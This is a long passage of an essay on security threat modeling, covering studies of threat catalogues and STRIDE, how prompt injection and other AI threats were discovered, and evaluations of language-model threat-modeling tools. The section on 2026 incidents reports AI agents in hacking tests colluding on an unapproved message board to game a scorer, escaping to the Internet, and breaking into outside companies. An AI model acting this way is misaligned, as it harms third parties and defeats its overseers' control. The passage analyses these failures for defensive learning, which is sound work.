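The most encouraging evidence that ordinary staff can find threats comes from air traffic management. *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reports that professionals with no security expertise who used a catalogue identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts who worked without one. In a companion experiment with 18 master's students, Labunets, Paci and Massacci (2015) found that a catalogue written for air traffic produced no better results than a general one, though the students considered it more useful.

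In 2023, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues published a fuller account that makes the first result less certain. They first interviewed 20 air traffic specialists with an average of 17.5 years of working experience. The more senior ones tended to see a catalogue as a way to check, after brainstorming, that they had forgotten nothing.

The experiments that followed used a plan to control airports from a remote tower, with cameras replacing the view from the window. The air traffic catalogue had 32 threats in 155 pages, and the general one had 621 threats in roughly 2,500 pages. Outside experts rated each set of results from 1 to 5, mainly on how specific the threats and controls were to the remote tower. Counting threats would have been pointless, because anyone could have copied hundreds of them from the general catalogue.

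| Participants | Catalogue |
|---|---|
| 18 students in nine pairs | Five pairs had the air traffic catalogue, four the general one |
| 6 professionals without security knowledge | One of the two |
| 4 professionals with security knowledge | One of the two |
| 5 professionals with security knowledge | None |

The benefit was clearest for professionals with security knowledge, who seemed to need a catalogue least. They got better ratings with a catalogue than without one, with p-values of 0.02 for threats and 0.03 for controls. These are close to the lowest p-value possible in an exact two-sided test comparing groups of four and five people. There are 126 ways to divide nine people into such groups, so even if all four people with a catalogue had outscored all five without, the test would give 2 / 126 ≈ 0.016. With only nine people, however, one expert doing unusually badly could have changed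 the result.

The 2023 account no longer supports the claim that professionals without security knowledge matched the quality of security experts who had no catalogue. The statistical tests showed neither a difference between the two groups nor equivalence. The students' ratings didn't depend on which catalogue they used, but every pair had one, so the experiment can't show whether having a catalogue helps novices.

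These papers should probably not count as separate confirmations, because the later article likely reanalyses the earlier experiments. The student experiment took place in February 2014 with 18 participants, the same number as in the 2015 paper. Labunets's doctoral thesis, *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2016), also reports one catalogue experiment with students and one with professionals.

According to participants' comments, experts used the catalogue as a checklist and a source of shared terms. People who knew less about security used it to find threats, and the size of the general catalogue got in their way. One professional who worked without a catalogue had watched his neighbours search the general one and said they were "lost in the pages", always coming back with the same two or three items. This is only one person's impression, but it is consistent with the students missing most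 of the threats in their own trees. A firm that gives the email assistant's team every list OWASP has published may also be giving them too much to search.

### One method, very different lists

Results often vary more between people using the same method than between methods. In the replication by Mbaka and Tuma, the best team in each group found ten valid threats and the worst found none. In 2016, Forrest Shull and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute compared STRIDE, the Security Cards and Persona non Grata, a method in which people describe particular attackers and work out what each would do. They also found that people using the same method could produce very different results. STRIDE did not produce repeatable results in any of these studies, so it was not systematic if that word means repeatable.

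Some of the variation comes from what a team assumes. Dimitri Van Landuyt and Wouter Joosen studied the assumptions people make during STRIDE analysis and how they use them to exclude threats. This is often reasonable, since every analysis has to assume something, but an assumption can also rule out a threat before anyone has thought about it. If the team with the email assistant wrote down "only employees add company documents", it could dismiss the supplier's brochure as a threat because an employee filed it, without noticing that an outsider wrote the text.

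In these experiments, a team can sometimes raise its recall by assuming that a threat cannot occur. One of the student teams studied by Scandariato and colleagues assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which ruled out attacks that fill it up. The researchers accepted the assumption and, fairly, took it into account when they counted what the team had missed. At the vehicle manufacturer, the STRIDE team agreed on some assumptions and never documented them, so no reviewer could have questioned them later.

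Firms want to know whether these methods and lists lead to safer software. Kelsey Fulton and colleagues came closer to answering that in 2022, when they followed 14 student teams through a course competition. The teams wrote programs to the same specification, then attacked one another's code. Teams that did thorough threat modeling tended to have fewer vulnerabilities. Counting vulnerabilities is a better measure than counting the threats on a list, because a vulnerability that rivals or researchers have found in working code is a real fault. But the researchers did not assign some teams to model threats and others not to. Students who are careful with a threat model are probably careful with their code as well, and 14 teams are too few to separate the effect of threat modeling from the effect of careful coding.

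### Branches that nobody missed

A team working from a list also has to judge how much the list leaves out, and people are bad at this. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree resembles an attack tree, but its branches are causes of a failure instead of an attacker's steps. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems, and people estimated what percentage of failures belonged to each. Two more groups saw trees without three of the named branches.

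| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing percentages into "all other problems". For the first pruned tree, that category should have received 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%, but people gave it 14.0%. For the second, it should have received 61.1%, but people gave it 22.7%. The missing branches included the starting and ignition systems, which are familiar parts of a car, and even professional mechanics underestimated what was missing.

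Researchers later replicated the effect but disagreed about its cause. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found it among hospitality managers who were judging why a restaurant might fail. In the same year Edward Hirt and John Castellan suggested that part of the effect comes from how people categorize causes. Someone who thinks of a loose cable, but finds no branch for the starting system, may count it under "battery". Some of the increase in the battery's share could therefore come from causes that people remembered but put in a different branch.

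The experiment suggests that a team will stop looking for threats too soon. A firm whose attack tree lacks the branch through the email assistant won't feel that anything is missing, just as the students who overlooked two thirds of their threats didn't. Adding an "other" line to a checklist is unlikely to fix this. Because the experiment asked people for percentages and not for new causes, it doesn't show that reading a list makes it harder to think of anything else. If it had shown that, teams would have a good reason to brainstorm before opening a catalogue.

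### What recall leaves out

Measuring recall requires a list of correct answers. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers compiled that list from threats they already knew about. A new class of threat can't be on such a list, so missing it doesn't lower a team's recall score.

A team that finds a new kind of threat may be penalised for it. Scandariato and colleagues accepted a threat as valid only if it clearly matched an item in the threat trees, and counted anything else as incorrect. One of their teams reported 18 valid threats and 3 invalid ones, a precision of 18 / 21 ≈ 0.86. If it had also found a real threat of a kind missing from the trees, its precision would have fallen to 18 / 22 ≈ 0.82 and its recall would have stayed the same. This scoring is a very poor way to test whether a method helps people find something new, though the researchers did not set out to test that.

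Suppose someone had run such an experiment on the email assistant in 2021, with a reference list of 50 threats that did not include prompt injection. One team finds 46 of the 50, a recall of 92%. Another finds 45, a recall of 90%, and also realises that the model may obey a stranger's email, which earns no credit because it is not on the list. If the experts later added prompt injection to the list, both teams would score 46 / 51 ≈ 90%. They would tie because recall counts every threat equally, even though only the second team had found the way a stranger could get the price list.

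Markers also have to decide how to count vague threats. At the vehicle manufacturer, the STRIDE team reported 15 threats with too little detail to assess, such as a remark that the phone could be hacked. Tuma and colleagues first left these out of the calculation, which gave the team a precision of 1. In the extended paper, they counted the vague threats as incorrect, and the precision of the same list fell to 0.4. Differences in precision between papers may therefore come from the marking rules rather than the methods.

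A method biologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate how many threats everybody missed, without asking experts for a list. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The fewer that do, the higher the estimate. At the second company, the two teams found 40 and 32 correct threats, and 14 were the same. The standard formula gives 40 × 32 / 14 ≈ 91 threats in all. The teams found 40 + 32 − 14 = 58 different ones between them, so by this estimate they missed about 33.

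That figure is very rough. The formula assumes that the teams searched independently and that every threat was equally easy to find. These teams used methods that sent them to different parts of the diagram, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high, while obvious threats that both teams were bound to find increase the overlap and make it too low. Even so, a firm could easily have two groups work separately before they compare lists, and a small overlap would be a reason to keep looking. The formula can't account for a threat that neither group could have imagined, because that threat would be on neither list.

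None of these experiments used an AI system. Despite the many new methods, there seems to be no controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares ways for people to find threats in AI systems. The closest is the 2024 test of ThreatFinderAI, but it had no comparison group and measured people against a list of threats already in the tool.

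## How the main AI threats were first found

Controlled experiments provide little evidence about how people find new classes of threat, but history offers a rougher test. People discovered adversarial examples, poisoned training data and prompt injection fairly recently, and most of them published accounts of their work. The published record probably overrepresents threats found through imagination, because a threat that a team spots on its own diagram and designs out before release rarely becomes a famous paper.

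### Before language models

An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Two groups described them in 2013, about three months apart. Battista Biggio and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, approached the subject as a security problem. They wrote down what an attacker might want, know and be able to change, then calculated which changes would get a malicious PDF past a program trained to detect such files. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying how image classifiers work when they found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture.

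The disciplined search by Biggio's group came first, by a few months, but the group had a real opponent to model. Spammers had been disguising their messages for years, and Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues had analysed the contest between spammer and filter mathematically in 2004. Szegedy's group had no attacker in mind when it made the surprising discovery of how small the change could be.

A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic, which anyone could have done ten years earlier, though nobody had a reason to. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour picture by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The numbers run from 0 to 1, and someone changes each by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the total rises by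 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015. Testing with random noise would therefore never reveal the problem, as Coral said of random inputs to a program.

Data poisoning began as theory. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Ming Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a learner whose adversary chooses some of its examples. They proved that for nearly any learning problem, no method can guarantee an error rate of ε once the adversary controls a share ε / (1 + ε) of the examples. A filter that must be wrong at most 5% of the time can't tolerate 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 4.8% of bad examples. Kearns and Li used the adversary as a mathematical device, a worst case that would cover errors from any source.

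Twenty years passed before Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a real filter useless. Two years earlier, Marco Barreno and colleagues had published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), which sorts attacks along three axes. One axis separates attacks that influence training (poisoning) from attacks on a finished model. A team that used those axes in 2006 would have had to ask about poisoning, long before most firms trained models on text from the Internet. This is probably the best historical case of a structured method identifying a threat before it became a common practical concern, though researchers were already publishing attacks on worm detectors that learn from examples.

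### Prompt injection and its descendants

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist who posted odd results from GPT-3, showed on Twitter that the model would ignore its instructions if the text it was processing contained an instruction to do so. Simon Willison, a programmer, wrote about the trick almost immediately and named it prompt injection, after SQL injection.

The public learned about prompt injection from Goodside, who was experimenting for fun, but a security company called Preamble had found it earlier. Preamble privately reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", which is the first known report of the flaw, and published its report only after Goodside's posts. The name suggests that people at Preamble were already thinking in terms of older security flaws.

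Kai Greshake and colleagues identified indirect prompt injection in a more methodical way. In February 2023, they considered what happens when an application feeds a model web pages or emails written by strangers. They observed that such applications blur the line between data and instructions. They then went through familiar kinds of harm, including fraud, data theft and self-spreading code, and worked out how each might happen. They tried several on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat.

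Malicious tool descriptions took even less imagination to find. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Each tool's maker writes a description that tells the model what the tool does, and users often never see the full text. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated that a tool's maker could hide instructions to the model in this description. By then, anyone who drew the description as a data flow into the model and asked whether an outsider could have written it would have found the attack. The firm with the email assistant would be exposed to it as soon as somebody installed an add-on for reading attachments.

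The table compares these dates with the first entry that OWASP, NIST or MITRE appears to have published for each class. The last row covers agents that exceed their task, the class that includes the 2026 break-ins.

| Threat class | First described or shown | Route | First catalogue entry | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | September and December 2013 | A model of the attacker; a surprise in basic research | MITRE's list of software weaknesses, 2018 | More than 4 years |
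| Poisoned training data | 1988 in theory, 2008 against a spam filter | Theory, then experiment | NIST's draft taxonomy, October 2019 | 31 years from the theory, 11 from the spam filter |
| Prompt injection | May 2022 in private, September 2022 in public | Analogy, probably; play | OWASP's first LLM list, August 2023 | 11 months from publication |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | Analysis of applications | The same list | About 5 months |
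| Malicious tool descriptions | April 2025 | Known class applied to a new standard | OWASP's agentic top ten, December 2025 | 8 months |
| Agents that exceed their task | 2016 in general terms, September 2024 in a security test | Theory and observation | OWASP's agentic taxonomy, February 2025 | Entry came at least 14 months before the break-ins |

A team that relied on catalogues would have been exposed to the threats in the first five rows for months or years before they were listed. This is a fair criticism of catalogues, although the delay has shortened since OWASP began keeping lists for language models. It is a weaker criticism of structured methods in general, because people who compile catalogues wait for evidence before they add an entry. Catalogues would therefore lag behind discovery whatever method people used to find the threats.

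None of the discoverers credited STRIDE, an attack tree or STPA, which is stronger evidence against structured methods. Biggio's group and Greshake's group worked systematically, but each built a scheme for its own problem. People who could do that already understood the technology well, and the usual argument for structured methods is that these methods help people who don't.

### Whether analogy would have found prompt injection

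Prompt injection resembles the confused deputy problem as well as SQL injection. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to keep its own authority separate from the user's request. The email assistant is in the same position when a stranger asks for the price list in a message.

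On this evidence, a disciplined search through old flaws might have found prompt injection before Goodside or Preamble did, though that is easy to say in hindsight. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff, who later ran the fault-tree experiment, gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war. He told some of them how it ended, and they judged that ending more predictable from the same facts than the others did. Anyone who picks SQL injection and the confused deputy out of fifty years of computer security, already knowing they have to match prompt injection, is making the same mistake.

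A fairer test starts from a list written before the answer was known. In 2021 MITRE published its 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, which it had not chosen with language models in mind. Four of them involve programs that run data as commands: cross-site scripting, SQL injection and two kinds of command injection. Two more, cross-site and server-side request forgery, are confused deputy problems, in which an attacker gets a browser or server to use its authority on the attacker's behalf. An engineer who asked what each entry would look like in a language model would have had six chances to reach the right idea. At ten minutes an entry, the whole list would take about four hours, and the first of the six is second on the list.

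She might still have dismissed all six, reasoning that a language model doesn't run commands. She would have had to try it to overcome that objection, so the search works much better for people who can experiment on the system than for people who have only a diagram.

Developers had access to GPT-3 from 2020, and every competent web programmer knew about SQL injection, yet nobody seems to have reported prompt injection for almost two years. This is partly because early versions of GPT-3 mostly continued whatever text they received. OpenAI made models trained to follow instructions its default only in January 2022, after more than a year of trials with customers, and Preamble reported the flaw about three months later. People therefore missed a flaw they could readily have found for somewhere between three months and a year and a half, which reflects much less badly on them than missing it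 for two years.

A routine search by analogy would probably have found prompt injection by early 2022, but not adversarial images in 2012. Nothing on a list of software flaws resembles a photograph altered in a way that people can't see but that changes how a computer classifies it, and the people who discovered such images were looking for something else. Analogy can also mislead even after it has helped find a threat, which was David C's objection to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection.

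### The break-ins of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations while four companies were testing how well the agents could hack. In the cases with published details, the agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. No outsider was attacking or directing the agents.

| Company running the test | Time of the break-ins | Date it became public | Outsiders affected |
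|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets; customers of two other services |
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | Three organisations, and 14 other systems that ran a malicious program |
| Meta | Not stated | 6 August | An unnamed third-party service |
| Google | May | 18 September | Three unnamed companies |

OpenAI's case was the largest. Its agents obtained working credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about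 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had already worked out their flags by a shortcut and wrongly believed that the scorer would reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

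The other three companies were using tests run by Irregular, a firm that assesses AI models for security risks. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model had Internet access that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about. The most serious harm was to a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model got into the company's database and reached several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it then took and used. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic has since searched more widely and now counts four incidents.

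Much less is known about the rest. Meta said that its model exploited a flaw in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances", as quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), but it refused to give NPR (2026) further details. Google disclosed its case only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* (2026), Google had seen no need to disclose it earlier because its model did no damage and stopped each time it identified the target as real. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said "the model acted appropriately", but the model was already inside a real company's network when it stopped.

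These cases involve four companies but provide less independent evidence than that number suggests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says all the later disclosures refer to the issue Anthropic first reported, and that it originated in a single test scenario. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The two companies agree that the Internet connection was unintended, so when judging who failed to foresee what, the Irregular cases are best treated as one failure that several AI companies shared.

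### Who had already named the threat

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described it in 2016, along with harmful side effects. That year OpenAI published an example in which a game-playing program circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing a boat race. OpenAI's technical report calls reward hacking a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier language models.

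A much closer precedent appeared in September 2024, when OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described a hacking test in which the practice target had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the setup of the testing system, used it to get access it was not supposed to have, and read the flag. OpenAI remarked at the time that the model had responded to an impossible goal by acquiring more resources. Nobody outside the company was harmed, but the incident otherwise followed the same pattern as the one OpenAI faced 22 months later, including the impossible task.

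Impossible tasks mattered a great deal in the 2026 test, ExploitGym. Its creators had warned that some tasks might have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. HAZOP's guide word "no" leads easily to the question of what the agent will do if it can't succeed.

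The catalogues had also covered the general threat. OWASP's agentic taxonomy of February 2025 included misaligned behaviour and rogue agents, and its December 2025 top ten ends with an entry on agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope, whose examples include reward hacking. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt had added covert coordination between agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July disclosures partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm for a narrow task, and reports that the company's earlier system cards had described both faults in its models.

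Some of what happened does look new. OpenAI calls it the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for others, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. The usual account of reward hacking, in which an agent pursues its own score, gives no reason to expect an agent to sacrifice its score for others. Foreseeing this in 2025 would have taken imagination, but protecting Hugging Face did not require foreseeing it. Keeping the agents off the Internet would have been enough, and OpenAI already had controls meant to prevent unauthorised connections.

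### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's staff saw the behaviour before it did any harm outside the company. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and cases of Internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a run of ExploitGym in which agents were again using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it and restarted the tests two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, more than six weeks after the first sighting.

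The threat was therefore well past the elicitation stage. People had described it in print, OpenAI had designed controls against part of it, and staff had watched it happen. The failures were in passing information between teams and deciding when to stop. In their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues also highlighted late orders to stop.

Hindsight bias can distort how we read these warnings, just as it distorts the comparison with SQL injection. A hacking test constantly produces suspicious activity, because that is what it measures. Irregular compares finding a real escape in such records to looking for a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack". Clarke offered a similar defence when the 9/11 Commission asked about suicide hijackings. The excuse is reasonable for the alert of 27 June, but less so for the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had just compromised one of its own systems.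 OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Nobody independent has checked this part of the story, because Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's handling of them.

Irregular's failure was of another kind. Its staff and customers had done threat modeling, and had identified a malicious employee who steals data from a production database as an important risk. They built a realistic test around that threat. The trouble came from the test itself, and from two assumptions about it:

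- The machines in the test could not reach the Internet.
- The name of the fictional company belonged to nobody.

Irregular normally checks its invented names against real companies and websites, but the check missed this one. An invented name can also become unsafe later if somebody registers it. Anthropic believed that the machines were offline and told its models so, and the models then treated real companies as part of the exercise. One model wrote early on that publishing its malicious program would be "NOT okay" on the real Internet, but later concluded that the Internet it had found was simulated.

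Someone who applied Coral's exercise to "the test can't hurt anyone" would have had to write down that the machines had no route to the outside, which an engineer can check in minutes. This required somebody to treat the test as a system worth analysing, but it didn't require a theory of how agents behave. Anthropic admits that a test with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", and says that it must change how it models such threats. The mistake falls under Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", because a team that never draws the test as a system won't ask what could go wrong with it. Defenders of imagination also have some grounds to claim this case, because people had to see that a safety test could cause danger as well as measure it.

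Reviewing results afterwards was unlikely to make up for the missing check. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts later. With 6 bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 4% chance of including at least one (1 − (1 − 1,000 / 141,006)⁶).

Anthropic had recognised that increasingly capable agents put its own systems at risk. In early April it started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work. The earliest break-ins also date from April, and Anthropic says the effort missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". It now asks outside testers to confirm before each run that the task has a solution and that the environment has no Internet access unless the test requires it.

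## Whether language models can do the imagining

People discovered the main AI threats, usually without a standard method. If a language model could make such discoveries, a firm could have it examine every new design for a few dollars, and the dispute between methods and imagination would matter much less. Several tools already use language models to list threats, and researchers have started to check the lists.

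### How Auspex turns a diagram into threats

In *Auspex*, Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built at JPMorgan Chase. The user uploads a drawing of a system, and a language model turns it into text through a series of prompts. One prompt asks for a full description of the parts, data flows, entry points and security boundaries. Later prompts ask for a shorter version, the features that deserve most attention, and the components the analysis must cover. Each prompt includes the answers to the earlier ones.

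The user then gives the model a role, such as experienced threat modeler or cloud security analyst, and prompts it to list threats. In response to further prompts, the model labels each threat with STRIDE letters and the property it endangers (confidentiality, integrity or availability). Producing the finished table takes minutes, while Crossman and colleagues say that doing the work by hand takes weeks or months.

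Auspex's builders call their approach "tradecraft prompting". The bank's threat modelers described their procedures and daily habits, and the builders wrote these into the prompts instead of training the model further. Each expert Thompson and colleagues interviewed relied on a private list of weaknesses, and Auspex in effect lets an expert's coworkers use such a list. The bank has published only simplified prompts, and the evaluation didn't compare Auspex with a plain request to the same model, so it's hard to tell how much the tradecraft adds.

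An early mistake can affect every later step. If the opening description of the email assistant called the company documents internal, the later prompts would repeat that, and the model might look for outsiders' text only in the mail. Users can edit the text at each step, but they would have to notice the mistake.

Eight of the bank's experts each judged the output generated with GPT-4-Turbo for one real system. They marked 85 of the 246 threats as false positives, which gives a precision of 161 / 246 ≈ 0.65. That is within the range of the student teams who used STRIDE, though the marking was different. The experts also agreed that 16 of the 85 false positives were realistic. Perhaps they meant that those threats were plausible in general but impossible in the system they were judging.

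Each expert had already written a threat model of the same system by hand, but Crossman and colleagues decided that these models were not standardised enough to serve as a reference, so they did not measure recall. Even a rough comparison would have shown whether Auspex missed anything the expert considered serious.

Seven of the eight experts changed none of the STRIDE labels, perhaps because the labels were right or perhaps because the experts were too busy to correct them. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models on classifying threats to 5G networks by STRIDE category. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough to rely on, although labelling threats matters less than finding them.

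### Lists that people can use and judge

Older tools such as the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool and OWASP Threat Dragon do not use a language model. The user draws a data flow diagram and the program applies stored rules to it. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024), in *I’m Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, showed 15 practitioners, mostly software engineers, the reports these two tools produced for an online immunisation system.

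The participants wanted detailed threats and remedies, and help deciding which threats to deal with first. They found the Microsoft report fairly useful because it named technical weaknesses they could look up and showed the relevant piece of the diagram. In the Threat Dragon report, 102 of the 133 threats had descriptions like "a generic tampering threat", and six participants never noticed that the report also contained more detailed descriptions. Neither report helped with priorities, since Microsoft's tool rated every threat "high" and Threat Dragon rated them all "medium".

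Language models can easily make vague threat descriptions more specific. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, contrast a rule-based tool's "User can be spoofed" with a model's description of an attacker who holds up a photograph to fool facial recognition. They argue that a useful description points to the flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system. Models don't always produce such descriptions. One tool listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a defence.

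A specific description is also more believable, which is a problem when it's wrong. Experts who knew the systems judged a third of the threats from Auspex to be false positives. *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, warns that models sound confident and write tedious text, so readers trust the output and get too bored to check it. Shostack grants that a model might still be better than no threat modeling, or than leaving it to untrained people.

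In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, a 2026 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack criticized an example from a technology website in which a chatbot had reviewed a small web program. It is unclear from the post which model wrote the answer. The chatbot reported several serious flaws, including SQL injection and passwords stored as plain text. But its list of assets mixed things worth protecting with ways of attacking them, and Shostack calls the threat model "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". He also objects that it began with assets, but this is partly a matter of taste, since Microsoft's guidance on AI recommends starting there.

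A model could also advise people on whether a threat that someone else has listed is real. Researchers have designed an experiment in which practitioners judge threats with no supporting material, with a model's advice, or with both the advice and a data flow diagram. They tried it on 41 master's students, mainly to improve the design, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether the advice helps.

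### What the evaluations measured

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for an expert's reference list by using two deliberately insecure applications with 70 known flaws between them. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, gave GPT-5 the diagrams and descriptions, and catalogues including OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one reported threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

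ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws at its best, and the Microsoft tool covered 39. They differed most on a chatbot for bank customers, where ThreMoLIA's best versions found all ten AI flaws and the Microsoft tool found none. This is good evidence that a model with up-to-date catalogues can recognise known classes of threat in a design, but it doesn't show that the model could do so without them. GPT-5's training data may also have included descriptions of the two applications, although the researchers renamed the applications as a precaution.

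*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built at Amazon Web Services that reads a program's code. The tool describes the system, lists threats, draws an attack tree for each, matches every step to a catalogue of attack techniques, and suggests defences. People can correct its work at three points. It reported exactly 12 threats for each of seven quite different applications, so the number probably came from the tool's design.

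The tool used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three AI raters and an AI checker scored the results. The tool scored 0.63 out of 1 overall, while a single request to the same model scored 0.68 and cost $1.33 per application instead of $7.78. The tool produced about 240 attack steps, compared with 87 from the single request, but the extra steps are useful only if somebody reads them.

ThreatForest also develops each attack tree separately, so it can't use what it finds about one threat when analyzing another. A tool that works this way could easily miss the fraud with the changed bank details, which depended on both a poisoned memory and misplaced trust.

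| Evaluation | Model | Judged against | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossman and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | One in-house expert per system | Not measured | 0.65 |
| Adamov and colleagues, ThreMoLIA | GPT-5 | 70 known flaws | 0.93 | Not measured |
| Adamov and colleagues, Microsoft's tool | None | 70 known flaws | 0.56 | Not measured |
| Leo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A panel of models | Not measured | Not measured |

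None of these evaluations reports both recall and precision. A tool can raise its recall by listing every threat it can generate, or its precision by listing only the obvious ones.

Language models look less capable when their output is compared with human lists. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with those of novices and experts, for two systems that recognise people by their physical features. The tools did poorly, especially on the threats that experts found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models suggested plausible threats that were missing from the list, but the researchers concluded that the output lacked an expert's depth and reliability. The newest models in the table date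 from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher, at least on known classes of threat.

Some tools use a threat model to help find flaws. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an agent that reads a program's code and writes down what an attacker controls, where the trust boundaries are, and which failures are out of scope. The agent then uses this threat model to decide where to search and what it may report. An error in the threat model could therefore cause the agent to miss a real flaw, or to find it and not report it.

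Reading code has another limit when the program is an AI agent. Static analysis traces how data moves through a program without running it, but according to *ACaM* (2026), ordinary static analysis can't follow data from the model to the tools it calls. In the email assistant, this is the step where a sentence in a stranger's email becomes a command to the mail tool. ACaM therefore combines static analysis with a language model to work out what an agent can do.

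### Whether models only recombine known threats

Language models learn from text people have already written, which doesn't include any class of threat that nobody has discovered. Sceptics argue that a model can therefore only recombine the threats described in that text.

The premise is true, but the conclusion matters less than it seems to, because combining familiar ideas is one of Boden's kinds of creativity and might have been enough to find prompt injection. A model's training data includes a great deal about both SQL injection and models that follow instructions, and going through MITRE's whole list of software weaknesses would take little compute.

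Shostack makes the argument more carefully. He suggests that much of what people call intuition is pattern recognition, and that a model may not pick up the same patterns as a person. But he admits that his intuition would not have predicted everything models can already do. He also discloses that he advises IriusRisk, which sells AI tools for threat modeling, so his scepticism goes against his commercial interest.

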